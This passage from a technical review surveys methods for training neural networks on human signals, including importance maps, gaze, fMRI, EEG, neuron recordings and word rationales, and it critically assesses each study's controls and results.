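total loss = classification loss + λ Σ ‖R/‖R‖ − A/‖A‖‖

where R is the human map, A is the network's attention, and the sum runs over the layers with an attention module. On the ClickMe pictures, the classification error fell from 53.9% to 49.3%. As a control, they replaced each map with a rectangle drawn around the painted area, and the error rose to 58.1%, so the detail in the maps mattered. The benefit was smaller with more data. When they trained on all of ImageNet, with maps for about 16% of the pictures, the error fell from 27.3% to 26.2%.

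Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, first used the ClickMe maps to score 84 existing networks. They correlated each network's saliency maps with the human maps, then divided by the correlation between maps from different groups of people. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate (85.8% on ImageNet) scored 22%. Only half of the networks scored higher than an average map that favours the centre and is the same for every picture. Fel and colleagues think the newer networks may owe part of their accuracy to shortcuts in ImageNet.

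Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, puts the loss on the gradients:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

g is the network's saliency map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the comparison covers both coarse and fine structure. z rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign keeps only the positive values, which mark the more important regions. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ.

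The harmonizer raised a vision transformer's (ViT's) agreement with humans from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Another network, EfficientNetB0, also became much more human-like but hardly more accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and agreement in existing networks is therefore not inevitable.

The loss directly trains agreement with ClickMe maps, so a better test is something it doesn't train. Fel and colleagues showed people and networks pictures with varying amounts of the important regions visible. The harmonized ViT's accuracy rose with the visible area much as people's did, while the ordinary ViT needed more of the picture. But the comparison networks were trained only to classify, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the human maps from the effect of adding any loss on the gradients.

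### GazeAct

A robot has to locate a button or handle precisely to press or grip it. In *GazeAct* (2026), Pani, Yuan and colleagues trained robots using the gaze of their human operators. The robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and output movements. These models normally learn where to look only indirectly, by copying demonstrated movements.

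Twenty people demonstrated 40 tasks, 15 times per person for each task, making 12,000 demonstrations in total. They controlled a two-armed robot remotely while watching the view from one of its three cameras on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze 300 times a second. Since the model uses all three cameras, Pani and colleagues estimated where each gaze point would fall in the other two views, using the geometry of the cameras and then matching visual details between the images. This worked for 71.0% of right-wrist images and 79.4% of left-wrist images. For the rest, they used the centre of the image as the target, so those targets contain no information about gaze.

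The model divides each image into patches. To turn gaze into a target, Pani and colleagues place a small blurred spot at each gaze point, combine the spots over a short time window, and add up the total in each patch. Dividing by the overall total gives a distribution G over the patches. The model's attention weights, taken from the last layer that combines vision and language, give another distribution, S. The training loss is

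loss = action loss + λ × KL(G ‖ S)

Suppose an image has four patches, the person looked mostly at the first, so that G = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the model's attention is even, with 0.25 on each. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.45

With λ = 0.001, this adds only 0.00045 to the loss. The penalty grows fastest when the model gives almost no attention to a patch where the person looked. After training, the robot no longer needs gaze data.

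Pani and colleagues tested 18 tasks with 100 attempts each. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and every task improved by 3 to 25 percentage points. Half of the attempts used altered scenes, with objects moved or unfamiliar distractors added. Success rose from 40.3% to 50.3% in the altered scenes and from 55.8% to 66.8% in the familiar ones. These gains are similar, so gaze seems to help the robot find things in general more than it helps it cope with changed scenes.

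The method also raised average success for a second model, OpenVLA, from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks. In a simulated benchmark, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%, even though the gaze came from people who only watched the demonstrations.

This success is a little surprising, since GazeAct puts its loss on attention weights, an approach that didn't help on VQA-CP. One possible reason is that a robot needs the image to reach a cup, while a question-answering network can produce an answer from the question alone.

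### Choosing λ and the target

Pani and colleagues varied λ and the target on six of the 18 tasks.

| Target | λ | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 0 | 59.5% |
| Operators' gaze | 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Operators' gaze | 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Operators' gaze | 10 | 38.0% |
| Saliency model | not stated | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | not stated | 55.5% |
| Uniform over patches | not stated | 49.5% |

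The useful range of λ is narrow. At 0.01 the gain disappears, and at 10 the robot does far worse than with no gaze. Since 0.001 is the smallest nonzero value tested, a smaller one might work better. Values of λ also don't carry over between set-ups. Linsley and colleagues used 6 for one training routine and 0.00001 for another.

The results for λ = 0.001 also appear in the main evaluation, so Pani and colleagues may have chosen λ using tasks they then reported. These six tasks gained 14.0 points on average, while the other twelve gained 8.8, which is the safer estimate of the gain on a new task.

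The uniform and central targets, used as controls, both lowered success, so pushing attention toward an arbitrary pattern doesn't explain the gain. The drop with central targets also suggests that using them where gaze transfer failed may be limiting the method.

The saliency model gives 7.7 of the 14.0 points, and the operators' own gaze adds the other 6.3. So a bit more than half of the gain doesn't require recording the operators' eyes, though it still depends on human influence because the model was designed to predict where people look in first-person video. Such a model is worth trying before collecting gaze. A further control, with real gaze shuffled between demonstrations, would show how much of the 6.3 points depends on looking at the right thing at the right moment.

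### Classifiers, X-rays and fake faces

Work on image classification has weaker controls. Li, Xue and Su (2025), in *Gaze-Guided Learning*, recorded the gaze of 20 people looking at enlarged, sharpened versions of all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They present gaze as a way to avoid shortcuts, and it raised a ViT's accuracy from 81.2% to 84.2%. This is weak evidence that gaze prevents shortcuts, because their classifier receives the gaze as an input, even at test time, so it has information from a person who has already seen the picture. They also didn't test on pictures where a shortcut would fail.

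*Follow My Eye* (2022) reported that classifiers diagnosed medical images better when trained to keep their attention consistent with a radiologist's gaze. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 910 trained models. Eight radiologists and trainees repeatedly read the same 80 chest X-rays, and the researchers blacked out whatever each reader hadn't looked at. They trained networks on the masked images, then fitted a new final classifier on the full images.

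Combining the gaze of three or more readers raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 5.3 to 7.5 points. One reader's gaze gave no significant gain, and the ViT got worse on every measure. The improvement carried over to one outside dataset but not clearly to another. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only the final classifier in the baseline but retrained the whole network in the gaze versions. That difference could account for some or all of the gain.

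Piland and colleagues tested three new losses against a baseline that penalizes the squared difference between a human importance map and the network's map for the correct class. The new losses also use the map for the wrong class. In detecting synthetic faces, two of them raised AUROC (where guessing gives 0.5) from 0.602 to 0.651, and the third reached only 0.609. On chest X-rays, all three did slightly worse than the baseline. Every version uses human maps, so the results compare loss designs and don't show whether human maps help.

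### The best-controlled test

Sarch and colleagues recorded gaze in 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. They gave a large model the picture, the question and a person's fixations, and it wrote out reasoning in which each step points to a location. They then trained a smaller model to imitate this reasoning, without adding a loss on attention.

The table compares several ways of using the fixations. The last column measures how much better the model's points predict human fixations than a uniform guess does. People's own fixations score 1.97.

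| Reasoning built from | Accuracy | Match with gaze (bits per fixation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| Every fixation, shuffled between pictures | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Fixations as optional suggestions | 65.3% | 0.84 |

The best version gains 9.8 points, 8.7 of which come from imitating the large model's reasoning without any gaze data. Copying every fixation gives the closest match with people but no better accuracy than copying fixations from the wrong pictures. Sarch and colleagues suggest that human gaze reflects limits of memory and perception that the model doesn't share.

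They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without using gaze. The version with optional fixations and the version without gaze both reached 68.8% accuracy, but the earlier gaze training had a lasting effect on how the model reached its answers. The gaze-trained model still matched human fixations better (1.15 against 0.99), and its points fell on or near what its text described 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.8% for the other model. It also explored the picture more before answering, whereas the other model tended to settle on an answer quickly and then check it.

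## Training on recorded brain activity

Brain recordings measure activity that comes before any response, so they carry more direct information about how people represent what they see and hear than behavioural data such as similarity judgments, importance maps and gaze. But they are noisier and much harder to collect, which affects how researchers train on them and how much they can trust the results.

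### What researchers record

The most detailed recordings show the activity of individual neurons and usually come from animals, because they require surgery. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded about 8,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. In a few people, electrodes on the surface of the brain record its activity, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) explain in *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* that surgeons implant these electrodes only when a patient's treatment requires it and usually remove them within days. The public dataset used in that paper covers nine patients listening to one 30-minute podcast.

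Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery. A scanner measures blood flow in tens of thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, typically taking one image every two seconds. After a burst of neural activity, blood flow takes 3 to 4 seconds to peak and another 4 to 6 to fall back, so each image blends the responses to many words of a story. Vaidya and colleagues had 18 to 20 hours of fMRI data from each of three people, which is a lot for the field.

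Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, tracks changes in brain activity from one millisecond to the next but blurs together signals from different parts of the brain. Lu, Wang and Golomb (2024) chose it for *Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment* because it is cheap and because they could use data from people who saw many pictures in quick succession.

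The brain's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. Li and colleagues showed their mice 100 of the pictures ten times each. The similarities they computed from single showings correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over all ten.

A network trained on such data might also learn the quirks of the instrument. Vaidya and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a speech model on fMRI and using it to predict ECoG from different people. The fine-tuned model did better than the original, even for fluctuations too fast for fMRI to capture. The improvement was small, with the power of the prediction error falling by 1.16% for fluctuations slower than 0.25 Hz and by 0.6% for faster ones. It remained when they kept only one fMRI value every four seconds, probably because most of the usable signal in fMRI is slower than that.

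### Matching, predicting and correlating

Researchers use three kinds of loss to train on these recordings. One matches similarity matrices, as in the work on human judgments, but the target similarity for each pair of pictures comes from brain responses instead of people's ratings.

Another adds an output head, a small extra layer that predicts the recorded responses from the network's internal activity:

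total loss = task loss + λ‖Wz − y‖²

Here z is the network's representation of an input, y is the recorded response to it, and W is the head's weights, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. After training, one can throw the head away.

The last kind uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted sums of the network's units and weighted sums of the recorded neurons that correlate as strongly as possible. The loss decreases as these correlations increase.

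Li and colleagues argue that matching similarities constrains a representation more tightly than predicting responses does, because a head can compensate for many changes in the representation. Suppose a voxel responds only to cows. One network represents each picture by two numbers, (cow, green), each 0 or 1, and another uses (cow, 10 × green). A head that reads only the first number predicts the voxel perfectly in both networks, so a prediction loss can't distinguish them. A similarity loss can, because the distances between pictures differ. In the first network, a cow in a meadow is at distance 1 from both a cow on a beach and an empty meadow. In the second, it is still at distance 1 from the empty meadow but at distance 10 from the cow on the beach, so the network groups pictures by background. CCA in its basic form also misses this difference, because stretching the representation doesn't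 change its result.

Human-like representations are meant to change which features a network relies on, but training it to predict brain activity may not do this. The network has to represent the cow somewhere, but it doesn't have to make the cow more prominent than the grass. In practice, training does put some pressure on the network to enlarge the features that help predict brain activity, because a head learns more easily from prominent features.

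### Mouse visual cortex as a regularizer

Li and colleagues were among the first to regularize an image classifier with large-scale brain recordings. Their mice watched 5,100 grayscale photographs for half a second each while free to run on a treadmill. Each mouse saw all but 100 of the photographs only once in a session, so the measured similarities between responses to different photographs were too noisy to use. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict every neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's pupil and its running speed, and used the predicted responses instead of the real ones. Similarities computed this way correlated at 0.73 with the averages over repeated showings.

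For each pair of pictures, the alignment loss was

[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

where S is the cosine similarity of the two representations after subtracting the average. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so a gap between 0.90 and 0.95 counts for much more than one between 0.10 and 0.15. Li and colleagues did not decide in advance which layer should match the mouse. They averaged the similarities from five layers, using weights that the network could adjust, and training usually moved all the weight to a single layer early in the network.

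They trained a standard network, ResNet18, to classify small greyscale pictures into ten categories. When they added the heaviest random noise to the test pictures, the regularized network classified about 50% correctly, compared with about 20% for the ordinary one. The regularized network did slightly worse on clean pictures. In further tests, a larger weight on the alignment loss made the network more resistant to noise, without the narrow optimum that Pani and colleagues found for gaze.

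Li and colleagues also tried adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change to a picture that makes a network misclassify it. The table shows the median size of that change, measured either at the most altered pixel or over the whole picture. Larger values mean the network is more robust. The VGG row uses similarities from a layer of another image classifier. They chose that layer because other researchers had found that it resembled the first visual area of the cortex, V1.

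| Similarity matrix used in training | Largest pixel change | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| VGG | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse data gives the best result on both measures, but a random matrix provides at least half of the gain. In the controls for random noise, shuffling the mouse matrix or using VGG's also helped somewhat, but less than using the real mouse matrix. Training on adversarial examples, the best defence at the time, was over eight times as robust by the first measure (0.029), but it tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training.

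Using similarities from the raw recordings did not give the same improvement. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise, which is plausible because responses to a single showing of a picture match the average responses poorly. But the predicted responses come from an artificial network, and its own tendencies could have contributed to the improvement. The VGG control partly addresses this, since it also uses an artificial network's similarities. A stricter control would train the same small predictor on responses to the wrong pictures.

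Li and colleagues could not say which aspect of the mouse's representation produced the benefit, and they call this the most important open question. Mouse data can at best provide features that mammals share, so the result is stronger evidence for regularizing with brain data in general than for regularizing toward human-like concepts.

### From macaques to people

Li and colleagues conjectured that matching later stages of visual processing would help more than matching V1. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues used a later stage, the inferior temporal cortex. They trained networks to recognize objects while a CKA loss pulled the networks' representations toward recordings from this area in macaques. According to the summary in Kapitonova and Ball's *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for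 Motor Control* (2026), the networks agreed better with human behaviour and resisted adversarial attacks better. The better agreement with human behaviour is the more interesting result here because the brain recordings came from monkeys.

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, tested the conjecture about later stages with human data. They used fMRI recordings of one person viewing nearly 10,000 photographs and selected seven brain regions, from V1 to TO, an area near the junction of the temporal and occipital lobes. For each region, they trained a stand-in network to predict its responses, so they could use pictures the person had never seen. They then trained seven copies of ResNet18 to classify photographs from 50 categories, each with an output head that predicted one region's responses.

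Of the four control networks, one had no extra head, one had a head that predicted the output of an untrained network, and two had heads that predicted V1's or TO's responses to the wrong pictures.

All seven brain-guided networks were harder to fool with adversarial attacks than the four controls, which were about equally vulnerable. Recordings from V1 and V2, the earliest regions, helped least, and those from TO helped most. Shao and colleagues found the same order with several kinds of attack, with recordings from three other people, and when they reused the networks to write captions. They also found it on a set of much smaller pictures, though the gains there were smaller.

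These controls gave clearer results than those of Li and colleagues, whose shuffled data also helped. This may be because an output head can fit a useless target without much effect on the rest of the network, whereas a similarity loss acts directly on the representation.

The increase from early to late regions is harder to interpret. TO may have helped most because it had the least noisy recordings and the most accurate stand-in. Shao and colleagues raise this possibility, and also note that TO is mainly known for its sensitivity to motion.

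To see whether ordinary regularization would have the same effect, Shao and colleagues trained five more networks with increasingly heavy penalties on large weights. Both brain guidance and weight penalties made a network's output change more smoothly as the picture changed. But when pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama covered in broccoli, the brain-guided networks classified them by shape more often. At similar levels of smoothness, the brain-guided networks also better resisted attacks designed for a different network. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) examines another explanation, that brain guidance simply makes networks rely on coarser detail.

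None of the controls replaced the brain data with another useful teacher. AligNet's control showed how much a network can gain from imitating a good model that was not trained on human data. A similar control here would show how much of the robustness requires brain data.

Lu and colleagues used EEG to make networks more brain-like, with less emphasis on robustness. They started from CORnet-S, an image classifier with four main stages named after visual areas, and made ten copies, one for each person in an EEG dataset. Each copy, called a ReAlnet, learned to classify pictures and to generate that person's EEG from activity in all four stages.

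Experimenters who record EEG need to be careful about the order in which they show pictures. Kapitonova and Ball note that researchers still dispute how to interpret some early work because of how the pictures were grouped into blocks. If all the pictures of dogs come in one block, a model can identify the category from slow drift in the signal alone. Lu and colleagues tested their networks on 200 pictures from categories that did not appear in the training data, and added a control trained on scrambled EEG.

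Each of the ten ReAlnets matched the EEG of the person it was trained on better than the original network did, and as a group they also beat the scrambled control. The largest absolute gain in similarity was 6 percentage points and the largest relative gain was 40%, so the 40% gain must have started from a similarity of 0.15 or less. Each network matched its own person best but usually still beat the original on other people's EEG. The ReAlnets also came closer to fMRI recordings of three other people. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* reports transfer in the other direction, with networks trained on fMRI matching other people's EEG better than the controls did. The networks therefore learned something about human vision that does not depend on the individual or the recording method. It is less clear how useful this is for anything besides predicting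 brain activity.

### Speech and language

In an early study, *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019), Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict brain recordings of people reading. The fine-tuned model predicted activity in language areas better than the original BERT, but according to Kapitonova and Ball, its performance on ordinary language tasks stayed about the same.

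Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, reported the first substantial benefit on such tasks. They used three speech models, Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's audio encoder, each with about 90 million weights. Earlier work had found that such models predict activity in the brain's language regions mostly through low-level sound features rather than meaning.

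Moussa and colleagues' method, brain-tuning, adds an output head that predicts fMRI responses from the audio a person was hearing. The researchers tuned a separate copy of each model for each of eight people, who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They dropped voxels with a noise ceiling below 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person.

Brain-tuning raised the match with language regions by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, on a story the models had not trained on. Whisper showed no significant gain. Moussa and colleagues then removed the part of each model's representations that could be predicted from low-level features, such as the sound spectrum and the phonemes, and measured the match again. The match fell less after brain-tuning in all three models, including Whisper, so it depended less on those features.

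The brain-tuned models also did better on speech recognition and most other tasks, the exception being recognizing emotions. The comparisons with other kinds of tuning help to explain why:

- With fMRI responses from the wrong parts of the story, models generally did worse than with the real ones, and the match with the brain fell below that of the original models.
- Further training on the same audio, without brain data, left task performance about where it started.
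- Imitating a much larger speech model helped somewhat, but generally less than brain-tuning.
- Imitating text models improved two tasks, identifying phonemes and classifying sentences by type. Brain-tuning gave its largest gains on the same two tasks.

Moussa and colleagues take the last result as a sign that brain-tuning adds knowledge of meaning, but identifying phonemes is an odd test of meaning. Their stronger evidence is that in the later layers of brain-tuned models, words moved closer to words with related meanings and further from words that only sound alike. For example, "divine" should be closer to "god" than to "divide".

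Brain recordings may be unnecessary if training a speech model to imitate a text model helps with the same tasks. Moussa and Toneva (2025) give the clearest comparison in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. They tuned one model on the combined brain recordings of three people, who each listened for about 16 hours, and tested how well it predicted phonemes and sentence types. Performance rose as they added data until it matched that of a model tuned on the representations of Llama 2, a text model from 2023. The brain data did no better on these two tasks than the text model's representations, which cost almost nothing to collect.

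Brain data has a clearer advantage when the aim is to model the brain. For people whose data played no part in the tuning, the jointly tuned model needed about a fifth as much fMRI data to match the original model's best performance. With all the data, it performed up to 50% better. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much data as the jointly tuned one. The joint model also transferred to 16 people listening to a different story. Moussa and Toneva did not get the same improvement by tuning on Llama 2 or on the audio alone.

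*Brain-informed fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in language models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to text in more than one language, fine-tuning language models on fMRI recordings from bilingual people. Kapitonova and Ball report that this improved performance on multilingual tasks. As with speech, it would help to know whether another language model could have served equally well as the teacher.

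### Models trained to predict the brain badly

Brain-tuning makes a model more brain-like. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) did the opposite, training language models to become worse at predicting brain activity while remaining good at predicting words. They argue that if the models then understand language less well, brain alignment must contribute to that understanding. They connect this to Mineault and colleagues' hope that brain-like models will be safer, but their tests cover only language.

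The models were BERT, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B, all small by current standards. The brain data came from two fMRI datasets, one of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book and one of six people reading stories from the radio show The Moth Radio Hour.

Each model had two output heads, one predicting words and the other predicting brain activity. Ordinary training would use the brain head's error to adjust the model's weights so that the head's predictions improve. Merlin and Toneva put a gradient reversal layer between the brain head and the model, which flips the sign of that adjustment. The head is still trained to predict brain activity as well as possible, but when raising a weight in the model would help the head, training lowers that weight instead. The model gradually loses whatever information the head was using, while the word-prediction loss keeps it fluent.

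The total loss was 0.1 times the word-prediction loss plus 10 times the brain loss, which was the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses. Squaring matters because a correlation of −1 is as informative as one of +1. Without squaring, the model could minimize the reversed loss by flipping the sign of the head's predictions, which would preserve all the information about the brain.

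To control for the effects of extra training on the text and of the adversarial set-up, Merlin and Toneva trained a second set of models in the same way, gradient reversal included, but with the fMRI images in random order. They call these models "brain preserving". Because the images no longer correspond to the text, the head can learn little from them, and gradient reversal should remove little information from the model. They compared a pair of models only if the two were equally good at predicting words in held-out text and the misaligned one was significantly worse at predicting brain activity. With BERT and the Harry Potter data, pairs for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

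They then trained simple classifiers on the models' frozen representations, using more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, morphology (the forms of words), reasoning and discourse. One task is to tell whether a verb agrees with its subject. They counted a win for a model on a dataset only if it was significantly better over six repetitions.

On average across all models and datasets, the misaligned models won significantly less often than the controls. The table gives the separate results. Its last column compares the original models with a third set that was brain-tuned in the usual direction.

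| Model and text | Misaligned worse than control? | Areas with a significant drop | Brain-tuned better than original? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Harry Potter | Yes (p < 0.001) | All five | No significant difference |
| BERT, Moth | Yes (p < 0.01) | Syntax, semantics | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | Not quite (p = 0.055) | None | Only in discourse |
| GPT-2, Moth | No consistent effect | None | Yes (p < 0.001) |
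| Llama, Harry Potter | Yes (p < 0.001) | Syntax, semantics | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, Moth | Yes (p < 0.001) | Syntax, morphology | Yes (p < 0.01) |

The results are weaker for GPT-2. With the Moth stories, the training significantly reduced the match with the brain for only three of six participants, and Merlin and Toneva attribute the inconsistent results to this. That is reasonable, since researchers can't measure the effects of removing something they failed to remove. But it doesn't explain the Harry Potter result, which narrowly missed significance even though the match fell significantly for seven of eight participants.

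The brain-tuned models beat the controls in all six settings, but they beat the original models less consistently. Part of the difference may come from gradient reversal, which the controls went through and the brain-tuned models did not. A fairer control would keep the shuffled images but omit the reversal.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a language model to keep its linguistic competence. Their design supports a causal claim because the two sets of models differ only in whether the fMRI images match the text, so the matched recordings must be responsible for the damage.

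But brain activity during reading depends on the syntax and meaning of the text. A model that must discard everything that predicts this activity will therefore lose some of its information about syntax and meaning, and do worse on tests of them. The same would presumably happen to a model trained to be bad at predicting some other rich description of the text, such as another language model's representations. That result wouldn't show that resembling that particular model is necessary for understanding language. This experiment would be a good way to test whether the brain is special. The shuffled images can't answer that question, because they contain almost nothing for a model to unlearn.

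The result shows that language models need some of the information that brains also carry, but not that they need to organize it as brains do. The misaligned models also predicted words as well as the controls, which suggests that word prediction doesn't require a close match with the brain, at least on the kind of text used in training.

The size of the damage is also unclear. A win rate measures how often one model is significantly better, so a small but reliable difference counts as much as a large one.

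### Copying motor cortex

While all the work so far concerns perception and language, Kapitonova and Ball applied the idea to movement, in a method they call Neuro-Dist. Their study also has the most informative controls, because one of them copies the animal's behavior instead of its brain activity.

They used recordings of neurons in the motor cortex of three macaques making reaching movements. The networks controlled a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. One type, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, received continuous feedback about the arm, while the other, a transformer, planned the whole reach from the starting position and the target. The loss was

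reaching error − α × min(1, i/60) × average canonical correlation

where i is the training step, so the pull toward the cortical data grows over the first 60 steps, and α sets its final strength. Kapitonova and Ball tried 40 values of α for each method, training 100 networks from different random starting points for each value. Once trained, the networks need no brain data.

The table gives the median error, in square millimetres, on the 28 targets used in training. "Shuffled" uses real cortical activity from the wrong reaches, and "movement" uses the recorded position and velocity of the monkey's hand.

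| Network | Monkey | No teacher | Shuffled | Movement | Cortex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | 1 | 58.4 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 33.7 |
| GRU | 2 | 60.7 | 50.1 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| GRU | 3 | 55.6 | 59.1 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Transformer | 2 | 31.4 | 28.5 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Transformer | 3 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 16.8 | 15.9 |

Training with cortical data outperforms training without a teacher in every row, and shuffling the data removes most or all of the benefit. Kapitonova and Ball also tried smooth random signals, artificial neural spikes and a hand-designed pattern based on reach direction. Overall, the cortical data significantly outperformed all of these.

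Movement data comes much closer to matching cortical data. Kapitonova and Ball repeated the comparison on eight targets withheld from training and on eight new directions, making 18 comparisons in all. Cortical data gave the lowest error in 10 and movement data in the other 8. When the results were pooled over monkeys and networks, cortical data was significantly better on the trained targets and the new directions, but not on the withheld targets.

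The advantage also depends heavily on one animal. Cortical data gave better results than movement data in all six comparisons for Monkey 2, but movement data gave better results in 8 of 12 for the other two monkeys combined. In tests with noisy feedback, cortical data was significantly better for Monkey 2, and there was no significant difference for the others.

The two come close, which is unsurprising because Kapitonova and Ball kept only the part of the cortical recordings that best predicts the hand's position and velocity. Much of what the networks copied from the cortex was therefore information about movement. Hand movements are also far easier to record than neural activity, so movement data is the better choice unless cortical recordings add something substantial.

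Kapitonova and Ball think it adds a property called low tangling. A network's internal activity is tangled if similar states soon develop in very different directions, so that a small disturbance can send the movement off course. For a state x_i that is changing at a rate v_i, they measure

Q_i = max_j ‖v_i − v_j‖² / (‖x_i − x_j‖² + c)

where j runs over the other states and the constant c prevents division by zero. Activity in motor cortex has low tangling. Training on it reduced the average Q of the GRU networks by 48% to 68%, although nothing in the loss mentions tangling.

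Every other teacher reduced tangling too, and for Monkey 3 the movement data reduced it more than the cortical data did. Across all combinations of monkey and method, less tangled networks tended to make smaller errors (a rank correlation of 0.69). This could mean that low tangling helps, or that tangling falls because a network has learned to reach well. Kapitonova and Ball propose testing this by removing one feature at a time from the cortical data and seeing which removals worsen performance.

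## Training language models on human rationales and eye movements

Researchers can collect a human signal for text without a scanner by asking people to mark the words that are the reason for a label. These words are called a rationale. For example, someone who labels the review "This sequel was truly dreadful" as negative would probably mark "truly" and "dreadful". A network that learns from labels alone might rely on "sequel" instead, if most sequels in its training data got bad reviews, and it would then misjudge a good sequel. The marks show that the label depends on "truly" and "dreadful" rather than "sequel". Eye tracking gives a less deliberate signal of the same kind by recording how long readers look at each word.

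### Three ways to train on marked words

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalize a network for being sensitive to parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant. For each example, the loss is

loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

where A_d is 1 if input feature d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, ŷ_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and the last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights θ. They shrink the gradients on irrelevant features and leave the relevant ones alone, because a confident network can have small gradients even on the features it relies on.

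Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. Penalizing gradients on the squares raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same as for digits without squares. This was an easy case, since they had added the squares themselves and knew exactly what to mark. Their advice on choosing λ₁ is more widely useful. Validation accuracy is a poor guide because the validation data usually contains the same shortcut. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, and found that being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

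Ross and colleagues used no human rationales in their experiment on text. A network learned to tell posts in an atheism newsgroup from posts in a Christianity newsgroup, and it associated "13" with Christianity and "edu" with atheism. They then trained a series of networks, penalizing each for using the words that earlier networks had relied on most. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, so many different rules fit the posts, and somebody still has to decide which one is right.

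Another approach trains the attention weights. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, use the loss

loss = task loss + (λ/H) Σ_h Σ_i (a_hi − d_i)²

where a_hi is the attention that head h in the last layer gives to word i, and H is the number of heads they train this way. The target d_i is zero for unmarked words and is split equally among the marked ones. The invented figures below show one head reading the five-word review.

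| | This | sequel | was | truly | dreadful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention before training | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Attention after training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Before training, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.25, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.52. Almost half of that total comes from "sequel". After training, they add up to 0.03. With λ = 1, the value that worked best for BERT, the penalty equals the sum of the squared differences.

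The last approach predicts the rationale before the label. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) train one network to select words and another to predict the label from the selected words alone. The loss adds the label and selection errors. If the first network drops "sequel", the second can't use it directly. But the first network takes the whole review as input, so its choice of words can still leak information about the label.

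### Gains before 2025

Stacey and colleagues worked on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if a dog is swimming in the premise and asleep in bed in the hypothesis, the important words are "dog", "swims" and "sleeping". The training set, SNLI, has about 550,000 pairs with human explanations. The table gives BERT's accuracy, and the first and last columns are averages over 25 runs. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model can't solve from the hypothesis alone, and MNLI is a different dataset.

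| Test | No rationales | Shuffled rationales | Real rationales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 89.8% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| MNLI | 72.4% | 71.4% | 73.3% |

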